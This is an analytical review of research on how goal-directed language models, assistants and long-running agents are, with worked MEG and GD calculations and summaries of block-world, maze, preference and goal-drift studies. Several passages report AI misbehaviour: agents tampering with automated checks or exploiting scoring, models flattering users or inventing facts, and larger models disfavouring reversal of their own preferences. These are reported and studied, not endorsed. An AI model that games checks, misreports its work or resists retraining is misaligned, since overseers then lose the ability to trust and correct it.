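Applied carelessly, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) makes a base model look far more goal-directed than a chess engine. If the target is the model's own text, which MacDermott and colleagues advise against, a utility function can simply assign high values to whatever tokens the model tends to write. With the right function of this kind, the imagined agent's probabilities are identical to the model's, and the score per token becomes

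MEG = log n − H

where n is the number of possible tokens and H is the average randomness, or entropy, of the model's choices. Suppose that n is 50,000 and H is 2.5 nats. The model then scores 8.3 nats per token, or about 8,300 for a page of 1,000 tokens. The chess engine in the earlier illustration collected 108 nats in 40 moves. The 8,300 nats measure only how far the model's writing differs from random tokens, and an equally predictable model that wrote nonsense would score the same.

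At the other extreme, a base model's MEG toward tomorrow's bread price is zero if the story it writes stays in a file that nobody opens, even when every character in the story is a baker who wants to raise the price. A useful measurement needs a target between these extremes, something outside the text that the text can change.

A town council might want to know whether residents support a new road. Many residents begin a letter and let a base model finish it, and a clerk counts each finished letter as one vote. Half of the residents support the road and half oppose it. The model finishes a letter in line with the writer's view 90% of the time, so half of the finished letters support the road. The best-fitting agent that aims to get the road built is one that picks either side with equal probability, so the model's MEG toward building the road is zero.

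The result changes if the target includes both the writer's opinion and the vote, and the utility function rewards votes that match the opinion. The vote matches in nine letters out of ten, so the model scores 0.37 nats per letter. If every writer had supported the road, the model would also have scored 0.37 nats per letter for the goal of building it. An observer who saw only letters from supporters could easily mistake the writers' goal for the model's.

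A utility function with a separate goal for every possible prompt can become almost as long as a description of the model itself. It would then explain no more than Shah's trivial utility function, and Kosoy's measure g would penalise it for its length. The goal "help the writer's side" can be stated to a human reader in a few words, but a program that worked out every writer's side from arbitrary text would need much of the knowledge in a language model.

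### Is prediction itself a goal?

A critic can reply that base models do have a stable goal, predicting text. Training reduces the same loss on every document, and the trained model predicts text very well. In a game that awarded points for guessing the next word, a base model would score highly and have high maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) toward scoring points. The goal of predicting the next token also explains why the same model can write a villain, a proof and a quarrel, which no single character's goal can explain.

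A system that aimed to predict well over the long run would have reasons to influence what it has to predict. While writing, it could steer toward text that is easy to continue, such as counting upward forever. If it had the means, it could also try to get easier prompts or stop anyone from switching it off. Matching the next token of a given text gives a model no reason to do any of this.

Training on fixed documents rewards a base model only for matching its predictions to the text. If the model gives a high probability to "cat" and the document continues with "dog", the next prediction still starts from "dog". Because the model's outputs can't change the rest of the document, the loss doesn't favour outputs that would make later text easier to predict. Where human writing is surprising, the loss even favours surprising text, because the model does best when its uncertainty matches the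 real variety of continuations.

Base models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence, especially when a program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random. Accurate prediction explains this more simply than steering toward easy text does, because text that has already repeated itself twice usually keeps repeating. If the model were seeking easy text, it should also move from varied text into loops when tokens are drawn at random, and do so measurably more often than human writing would lead us to expect.

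Another test is to change the consequences of the model's output. The coin player who wants to win switches guesses when the coins change. For a given text, a base model computes the same probabilities whether a program adds the chosen token to the text, deletes it or prints it. Those probabilities can change only if someone describes the new consequences in the text, and the model then continues a text about those consequences.

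Prediction is therefore a goal only in a weak sense, much as "match the search" is for Leela's policy network. Calling it the model's goal describes the outputs well but gives no reason to expect the model to pursue any effect in the world. This argument assumes that the model is trained on fixed documents. It doesn't cover a model that is later trained using scores for text it has written itself, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

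### Characters that pursue their goals capably

Even if the simulator has no goals, its characters might be dangerous. A base model that can write like a competent fraudster will produce emails that defraud people if someone sends them. Shanahan and colleagues accept this, writing that once role-play has real effects, through the user or through tools such as email, the distinction between acting for oneself and playing a character who does so begins to look "a little moot".

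A character can also influence its own story. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* retells anecdotes about base-model stories in which a character introduces a magic book and declares that whatever is written in it will happen. The character then writes in the book, and the story follows what it wrote. The book's words become part of the text from which the model predicts, so they affect everything after them. The anecdotes come without a count of the stories in which the book had no effect. A reader who knows stories about magic books would predict the same course of events, so the anecdotes don't show that the character is directing the model.

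The objection is right about the danger, but it concerns what a base model does in one context. The villain's goal ends with his scene, and the same model can write the detective who catches him as readily as it writes his escape. The model also doesn't have to make a character as capable as it can. Karvonen's chess model played terribly after terrible opening moves, and a base model asked to continue a foolish fraudster's emails may write a foolish fraud even if it could write a more competent one.

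A character's goal can have little effect if the character lasts for only one paragraph. A program could sustain the goal for much longer by keeping the same character description in the context and carrying out every action the model writes. Much of the persistence would then come from that program.

### Planning within a text

Although a base language model is trained to predict one token at a time, its training can favour look-ahead, because information about later words can help predict the present one. A poet who wants to end a line with "night" chooses the earlier words to lead there, so a model that represents the likely rhyme in advance can predict those words better. The network can also reuse activations from earlier words when it processes later ones, so training can reward calculations that are useful only several words later.

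Jenner and colleagues showed that a network that chooses one move at a time can look ahead in this way. But their network learned from an engine's search, so the results are not direct evidence about base language models. In the game of twenty questions, the chatbot's answers seem to describe one object although it hasn't chosen any, which shows that a coherent text doesn't require an early decision.

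A base model that plans extensively could continue a quarrel by planning a strong argument for one participant and an equally strong rebuttal for the other. Planning makes a model better at pursuing whatever goal the text calls for, so in that respect it is a capability. It would be evidence of a stable goal only if the plans led toward the same outcome in unrelated texts.

### Consistent answers to forced choices

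Forced-choice tests might reveal a stable goal in a base language model. A researcher repeatedly asks the model which of two outcomes is better, then checks whether a single utility function fits all the answers. If larger models answer more consistently, as some critics argue, they may be developing values of their own.

Studies of trained assistants can't settle this for base models, because later training has given an assistant a fairly constant character. A base model continues a list of questions and answers as it would any other document, by predicting what the implied author would write. If the preamble describes a nurse, the likely answers are those a nurse would give, and they change if it describes a gangster instead. Andreas makes the same point about beliefs, arguing that in a model trained on authors who disagree, a belief belongs to the agent whose text the model is continuing,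 and that there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have one.

Even without a preamble, the answers may be consistent, because the model has to write as some author, perhaps the typical author of such questionnaires. A larger model should also imitate this author more consistently. A convincing test would therefore use many implied authors and look for a preference that stays the same across all of them. It would also need to compare the answers with behaviour, because a model can select "save the forest" in a questionnaire and then write a loggers' manifesto when the next prompt calls for one.

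### No goal, many goals or an undetected one

"Base models have no stable goal" could describe a model whose writing shows no goal at all, one whose goal changes with the context, or one with a constant goal that nobody has detected. The council's letters show how these cases differ.

| Situation | What happens to the letters | MEG toward building the road | MEG toward the writer's side |
|---|---|---|---|
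| No goal | Each finished letter supports the road or opposes it at random | 0 | 0 |
| Many goals by context | 90% of letters support the writer's side | 0 | 0.37 per letter |
| A constant goal behind the others | 95% of the letters begun in favour of the road stay in favour, but only 85% of those begun against it stay against | 0.005 per letter | 0.37 per letter |

In the last row, 55% of all letters support the road. The evidence for this preference is about 70 times weaker than the evidence that the model follows the writer, so a few dozen letters would hardly reveal it. A thousand letters would provide 5 nats of evidence, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

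A preference of this size still might not be a goal. If most of the letters in the training data supported new roads, an accurate predictor would tend to support them too. To tell the difference, the researcher could vary what the letters achieve, for example by stating in some prompts that the clerk counts letters in favour as votes against. A model that aimed to get the road built would then tend to write letters opposing it, while a model that had merely read many letters in favour would have no reason to switch sides.

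When a base model continues text written by people with aims, it is usually best described as having many goals that change with context. It follows whatever goal the text expresses, such as completing a proof, carrying out a villain's plan or arguing each side of a quarrel in turn. The toy encyclopedia shows how training on many authors can produce this behaviour. Other text, such as a list of dates or a table of rainfall, expresses no particular goal for the model to follow.

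An undetected goal is harder to rule out, because measuring the wrong variables can also produce a low MEG. Text prediction gives little reason to expect a constant goal, since the training documents reflect many different goals, but nobody can test every context. On present evidence, a base model belongs in the cell for broad and weakly goal-directed systems. Its goal-directedness is weak across all contexts taken together, but within a single context it may pursue a character's goal with considerable skill.

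## Assistants: goals supplied by the prompt

A base model given the sentence "Translate this letter into French" may well continue with another exercise, as if the sentence came from a textbook, whereas an assistant translates the letter. If the user then asks for objections to the letter, the assistant stops aiming at a translation and writes objections. An assistant is a policy whose input includes its goal. It gives each action a the probability π(a | x), where x contains the instruction and the rest of the prompt. The same weights can therefore translate, criticize or try to lose a game.

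Developers turn a base model into an assistant with two kinds of further training. Instruction training still teaches the model to predict text, but the text consists of requests followed by good answers, so a model that continues the document also carries out the request. In preference training, people or another model compare the model's answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Unlike training on fixed documents, preference training rewards an effect on the world, because an answer has to please whoever judges it. The model can learn to do this by solving the user's problem, but also by flattery.

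### Obedience in nats

Suppose a system answers questions with one right and one wrong answer. Half of the prompts tell it to give the right answer, half tell it to give the wrong one, and it always obeys. Its answers are right half of the time, so the goal of giving right answers predicts them no better than a coin toss. Its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) toward right answers is therefore zero, even though it follows every prompt.

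MacDermott and colleagues point out that the target variables for such a system must include the instruction. If the utility function gives a point whenever the answer matches the instruction, the obedient system earns every point. Its goal-directedness score is then 0.69 nats per question, the maximum for a choice between two options.

| System | MEG toward the right answer | MEG toward what the instruction says |
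|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always answers rightly, whatever the instruction | 0.69 | 0 |
| Answers rightly 90% of the time when told to, and wrongly 60% of the time when told to | 0.05 | 0.13 |

A test made up only of requests for right answers can't distinguish the first two systems in the table. The system in the last row follows instructions 75% of the time and is right 65% of the time. It might follow instructions poorly in general, or it might follow them well but less reliably when told to give wrong answers.

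A goal can also remain vague after someone has written it down. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether receiving the legal rights to cheese satisfies the goal of obtaining it. An instruction to build the tallest possible tower is similarly vague, since it doesn't specify how much effort the last centimetre is worth.

### Comparing what a model does with what it could do

A low MEG toward the instruction can mean that a system doesn't try, or that it tries and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by measuring a model's abilities first. They define goal-directedness as

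GD = (actual − random) / (best possible − random)

Here "actual" is the model's average result on a task, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "best possible" is the average result the model would get if it made full use of its measured abilities. A GD of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative GD means it does worse than chance. A GD above 1 is a sign that the researchers have underestimated the model's abilities.

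The tasks take place in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues estimate the best possible result as follows:

1. Ask the model, as a separate task, to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors over many runs.
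2. Take the true heights of the blocks in the tower task and add an error drawn from that record to each.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and note the true height of the tower they make.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the average.

With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15.0 cm on average, and a builder who knew every height exactly would average 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's measuring skill would allow an average of 17.3 cm, but its towers average only 16.6 cm. It has gained 1.6 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.3 cm, so its GD is about 0.7. A model that measures less accurately, with skill that allows only 16.6 cm, would have a GD of 1 if its towers also averaged 16.6 cm, because it would be making full use of its skill.

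| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities that the researchers test separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, and also build the towers one action at a time | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
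| Combined | Measure the blocks first, then plan and build the two towers | All of the above |

In the building tasks, the environment replaces an average of one in five of the model's chosen actions with a random one, and one in five status updates contains an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

### What the block tasks found

Everitt and colleagues queried eight models in March and April 2025: Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted each task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Several models made full use of their abilities on the cognitive effort task. None clearly did so on the information gathering or combined tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the shortfall may be noise.

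The shortfall often came from measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got a reading of 11.32 cm for one of them, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took none and built a poor arrangement.

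One measurement is too few for this task, because the heights of five random blocks are about 0.8 cm apart on average, while a single measurement of a 9 cm block is typically off by 0.9 cm. Nine measurements would reduce the error to 0.3 cm. The model could evidently work out that it needed more data, so its failure resembles that of Leela's policy network, which often computes a winning move in its middle layers and then plays a different one.

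Goal-directedness (GD) didn't always match performance. No model was perfect on the plan and execute task, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their GD was lower. In a separate check, the length of the conversation didn't explain the shortfalls.

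The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and two other tests gave a similar order. In one, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Willingness to rebuild matched the goal-directedness ranking except for the Gemini models. In the other, the researchers counted how often a model measured a single block before estimating, with each further measurement adding less information. The counts matched the ranking except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but a high count is ambiguous because weaker models sometimes get stuck repeating the same action.

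Everitt and colleagues also added encouragement or discouragement to Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompt on the information gathering task. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the towers were far below what full use of its abilities should have produced, which is a little hard to reconcile with the model's near-perfect GD on that task in the main experiment. Still, if effort came entirely from the prompt, asking for more effort should have closed most of the gap.

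### The assumptions behind GD

GD is accurate only if ability is measured accurately. A model may fail a larger task because it can't work out how to combine the steps, which would reflect a lack of planning ability rather than effort. In the logs, models nearly always had the right approach, but in three of the four tasks the researchers had to add a hint before every model reliably understood that its first arrangement might not be the best. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a short task than on a long one. If it holds back equally on both, its measured ability is too low and its GD looks perfect.

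Not every task splits into parts that researchers can test separately. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that goal-directedness is a lasting property of a model, so that measuring it on tasks with blocks gives some evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. The stable ranking of models gives this assumption some support, but it comes from eight models and a single kind of environment. Everitt and colleagues would like to see tests on hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

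GD also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, which would give it a reason to stop measuring. On this reading, the measurements are missing because the model has other aims besides the one the user supplied, not because it pursues a goal weakly.

Rajcic and Søgaard see some promise in taking ability into account. One of their examples replaces the mouse looking for cheese with a stone, which can't move. They suggest that the method could handle this case because the stone's abilities severely limit its best possible behaviour. But the stone's actual, random and best possible results are all the same, so the formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined. That is reasonable for a stone, since nothing it does could be evidence of effort.

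### A later test in a maze

All eight models are now old, and assistants have become much more capable since. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested a newer one, GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI has published, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model was given a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. Across 3,000 runs, the grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

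The model made more mistakes on harder grids. Every move was optimal (on a shortest path) in open grids, but only 67% were in mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. These changes don't affect the difficulty, so a model that had merely learned to favour certain directions should have done worse after some of them.

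Arghal and colleagues then placed a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Given the prompt's goal, the model therefore also pursued an intermediate step needed to reach it. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves in that grid were toward the key.

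In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. If we treat this as a single choice between two paths, its MEG toward the key is about 0.06 nats, compared with 0.69 for a system that always picks it up. The key lowered the model's rate of reaching the goal from 76% to 71%.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from text about games that picking up keys means progress, and that the prompt's goal doesn't fully suppress this association. The prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have led the model to treat keys as important. A run without that explanation would help separate the two influences. If the tendency to pursue keys came from training, it would be a small example of an aim that the user didn't supply.

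The experiments used only fully visible maps. When the model had to discover the maze as it went along, it ran into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more powerful OpenAI model, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. Its written reasoning focused on its current position and left out earlier moves. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to a lack of similar problems in training. They excluded partly hidden mazes because they couldn't tell whether failures came from poor ability or weak pursuit of the goal.

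### Maps and plans inside the model

A model that fails to reach the goal may still be pursuing it but have a wrong picture of the maze. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, and found that they contain a rough one. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal, which matter most for the task, within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls.

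Next, they compared the model's moves with the best moves on this reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, an average of 58% were optimal on the reconstructed one. They take this as evidence that an inaccurate map, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explains many failures. But the 58% is hard to interpret without a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the player closer to the goal, so even a wrong map would make many moves look optimal. The share ranged from 37% in mazes to 88% in the most open grids where mistakes occurred.

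The real maze also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did, with 87% of moves optimal on the real maze and 83% on the reconstruction. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the reconstruction's figure above 87%, but also gave each move more chances to count as optimal.

Another probe tested for plans by predicting the model's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't use its guess about one move to work out the next. From activations recorded before the model's written reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. Its accuracy on the next move alone was 42% before the reasoning and 66% after it, compared with 25% by chance, but the map was harder to recover after the reasoning than before. The reasoning apparently shifts the activations from the layout of the maze toward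 the next action.

The probes show that the information is present in GPT-OSS-20B, but the evidence linking it to behaviour is weak, and we still don't know how the model uses it. In chess, Jenner and colleagues changed Leela's choice of move by patching the activations of one square at one layer. Arghal and colleagues tried similar patching on GPT-OSS-20B, but its moves changed only when they patched all layers at once and at particular places in the text.

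Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal. This result matters less for assistants than it seems to, because an assistant uses the same weights for every instruction, so we shouldn't expect to find the user's goal in them. Arghal and colleagues instead read the activations while the model worked on the task, when the prompt's goal could already have affected them.

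Their other objection applies well to assistants. A mouse can learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow, so its surroundings help determine what it is looking for. Similarly, an assistant's goal depends partly on text that someone else wrote, and a description of the model alone would omit that text.

### What stays the same when the prompt changes

Some of an assistant's behaviour stays the same whatever the user asks. It may refuse to help with a burglary however the request is worded, and it tends to refuse politely. Longreads' *What Is Claude?* (2026) quotes a comparison of Anthropic's assistant Claude to a contractor, who builds what clients want but follows certain rules.

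Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as one character that later training brings out, which would explain this constancy. Its habits would persist between tasks as a character's habits persist between scenes. Some of them, such as Claude's conversational manner, come from deliberate training. Others seem to carry over from the humans it is modeled on, as when Claude once told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

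Even if an assistant plays a single character, that character may not be coherent. The forum essay *LLMs roleplay characters* claims that the major developers other than Anthropic make almost no effort to give the Assistant a consistent personality. According to the essay, they train for a list of desired behaviours, and the model has to infer what sort of person would show them all. This is one commentator's opinion, but it is a reason not to assume that a list of trained behaviours amounts to a goal.

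The character can also change without users asking for it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes how xAI's chatbot Grok, for a short time, sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. It also mentions subtler changes, such as models starting to flatter users or make up facts. If developers can use persona vectors to strengthen or weaken such a trait inside the network, the trait doesn't depend only on the prompt and isn't necessarily permanent.

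### Do assistants have preferences of their own?

Refusals and manners limit how an assistant carries out a task. A stronger claim is that assistants prefer some states of the world to others, whatever their task. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models with 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour the first option.

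They then looked for a utility function that fits the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

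The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models gave cyclic preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in under 1% of triples, whereas random answers would do so in 25%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

Some of the fitted values are disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. This could be an early sign of resistance to retraining, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist.

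The ratio of ten to one depends on a calculation that can exaggerate small differences. The researchers fitted a curve a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. If d is 0.23, the rate is 1.26 to 1 when a is 1, and 10 to 1 when a is 0.1. With typical variances of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 59% of the time in both cases. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that nationality strongly affects the model's choices, or that the number of lives has little effect on them, which would be a different but also serious fault.

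A more basic weakness is that the study relies on stated preferences. The models chose between descriptions, and their choices had no consequences. One experiment asked open questions instead, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences carry over from one kind of question to another, but the answers are still only stated preferences. A test of goal-directedness would measure whether the model's work on an ordinary task shifted the outcome toward what it said it preferred.

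In one of the study's experiments, a prompt easily replaced these preferences. To compare the models with American politicians, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, answer as more than 30 politicians and party averages. The resulting utilities divided clearly into left and right, although the same model produced them all. Without such a prompt, most models clustered together politically. The fitted utilities may therefore describe the Assistant, as Marks and colleagues' account would suggest, rather than everything the model can be prompted to do. Further training can also change them. In another experiment, the researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new situations.

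Philosophers disagree about what it would take for such preferences to be real. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that this view allows even very simple creatures to have desires and doesn't require consciousness. Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), which Arghal and colleagues cite, applies interpretationism to an assistant. On this view, an assistant's answers to a questionnaire are evidence of its preferences, but so is everything else it does, so a preference that explained only the answers would explain its behaviour poorly.

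*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) treats internal representations and dispositions to act as separate questions. This distinction applies to Mazeika and colleagues' finding that a model's fitted utilities can be predicted from its activations, more accurately for larger models. The finding is evidence that the network represents how it ranks outcomes, but not that the ranking guides what it does when a user gives it a task.

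### A task within standing aims

On the simplest view, an assistant's goals come only from the prompt. This explains why a model with the same weights can build the tallest tower for one user and two equal towers for the next, and why Llama can answer as either a left-wing or a right-wing politician. But even a perfectly obedient assistant needs a tendency to follow instructions, and that tendency doesn't change with the prompt. A base model given the same instructions may write another exercise instead of following them.

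On the alternative view, the prompt sets a task within aims the system already has. The two views differ in how they describe the system that obeys 75% of the time. Its MEG is 0.13 nats for a utility function that values only obedience, 0.05 for one that values only right answers, and 0.19 for one that values both. The best fit gives following the instruction about one and a half times as much weight as being right. On this description, the system follows instructions fairly reliably but has a preference against wrong answers, rather than following instructions carelessly.

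Such explanations need further testing, because two weights can fit any two rates of obedience, just as Shah's utility function can fit any policy. The extra aim is worth ascribing only if the same weights also predict the system's behavior elsewhere, for instance when it is prompted to argue for a false claim or to take an exam as a weak student would.

A standing disposition may be a rule rather than an aim. For example, an assistant that refuses to help with a burglary may simply have a rule against giving such help. A researcher could test this by describing a situation in which helping with one burglary would prevent ten others. An assistant that aimed at fewer burglaries would have a reason to help, while one with a rule about its own conduct would refuse. MacDermott and colleagues' warning about targets applies here, because any consistent rule would look like a goal if the utility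 function were defined over the assistant's own words.

On present evidence, the claim that an assistant's goals come only from the prompt is too strong. Refusals, and perhaps a preference for finishing quickly, persist across many tasks, and GPT-OSS-20B was drawn to the useless key although the prompt's goal gave it no reason to go there. But most of these dispositions limit or distort how an assistant does a task, and none of these experiments shows an assistant steering unrelated tasks toward one outcome of its own. The fitted utilities are the best candidates for such an outcome, but they have not yet been tested in a setting where the model's actions have consequences.

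An assistant's place in the table of breadth and goal-directedness therefore depends on the target. It is broad and weakly goal-directed, like the base model, if the target is a single outcome that stays fixed for all users. It is considerably more goal-directed if the target is whatever the current user asked for, though the models in the block world often did less well than they could have.

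## Assistants run on long tasks: how much goal-directedness is added

An assistant that answers a single message has little chance to persist at a task. If a user asks it to repair a program, it writes its best attempt and stops, whether or not the repair works. A long-task agent is the same kind of model inside a loop that lets it test the repair, read the error and try again. It can go on for hours and looks much more like a system with a goal, though some of that appearance comes from the loop.

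### The loop, the written task and the record

The program that runs the loop, often called a scaffold, works roughly as follows:

1. Give the model the written task, a list of tools such as a web browser, and the record of everything it has done so far.
2. Let the model write its next action.
3. Carry out that action and add the result to the record.
4. Repeat until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out.

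When the record grows too long, the scaffold may replace the oldest parts with a summary, or the model may keep notes in a file. These notes give an agent a place to record a decision, which the chatbot in the game of twenty questions lacked.

The agent draws each action a from π(a | g, h), where g is the written task and h is the record. Persistence could come from π, g or h. The weights, which determine π, may give the agent a tendency to keep working on unfinished tasks. The task g may require persistence, and the loop presents it again at every step. The record h may contain so many steps in one direction that another such step is the most likely continuation, as it would be for a base model. A researcher can separate these influences by changing one and holding the others fixed.

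### Training on finished tasks

An agent's actions change what it sees next, whereas a base model's outputs don't affect the documents it trains on. Developers can train an agent on how a whole attempt turns out, for example with the reinforcement learning used on single answers in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

If two of eight attempts to repair a program pass an automatic check, the average score is 0.25. A common method then gives every action in a passing attempt a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every action in a failing attempt a weight of −0.25. If the agent in a passing attempt read an error log at step 3 and needed the information at step 40, step 3 gets credit too.

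Such training favours checking, retrying and recovering from mistakes, so it should put some persistence into the weights. It also rewards any attempt that passes the check, so if an agent passes by tampering with the check, tampering becomes more likely. An agent trained this way could end up more firmly directed at passing checks than at doing what the user wanted.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, summarises performance on long tasks in a single number. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Human experts first do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. The agent then makes six attempts at each task,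 and METR fits a curve to its success rate. Such a curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, because P is one half when t equals h.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the horizon measure and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. This raised the value for GPT-5 by 55%, to 214 minutes, with no change to the model, and put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. METR has since put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The last figure is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

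A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans. Agents typically work several times faster on the tasks they complete, so they don't work alone for 12 hours. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, since many agents could share them out.

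Long tasks of this kind require both capability and persistence, and the horizon measures the two together. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 0.5% chance of making a mistake it can't repair and a 0.5% chance of losing track of the task or giving up. It then has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. Eliminating either kind of failure, with the other unchanged, would double the horizon to 138 steps.

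*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to a mistake takes both the skill to find another approach and the tendency to try one. Running the same task several times helps a little to distinguish the two. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed probably required something it couldn't do, while lapses in persistence could more easily explain the mixed results.

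The horizon also depends on the scaffold, which METR chooses and adjusts for each model, and on what METR accepts as success. Its staff look for runs that exploited the scoring and rescore them where necessary. An agent determined to get a high score by any means could therefore have a shorter horizon than a less determined one.

### Agents that drift from their goal

The *Technical Report* on goal drift by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested persistence more directly. A language model managed a simulated investment fund and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks forced it to choose between profits and low emissions. News articles and emails pushed it toward the other goal but contained no order to switch. Drift is the share of its budget that the model invests in line with its goal without this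 pressure, minus the share with it. A fall from 80% to 60% is a drift of 0.2.

The researchers ran four models of that period 20 times each. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift over 30 trading quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt included a few more sentences saying that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one. The more capable models didn't drift less under the plain prompt. With the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted by more than 0.9, and the smaller models from the same families by 0.5 to 0.6.

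The emails worked best when they appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by explaining how a change of strategy would help pension funds. The agents may therefore have departed from their written goal partly because they were already disposed to pursue other aims.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to its real goal, cutting emissions, and then notice when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the real goal almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, a log of over 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, its purchases never drifted from that goal, though it sometimes failed to sell stocks left over from the temporary phase. Every model was worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

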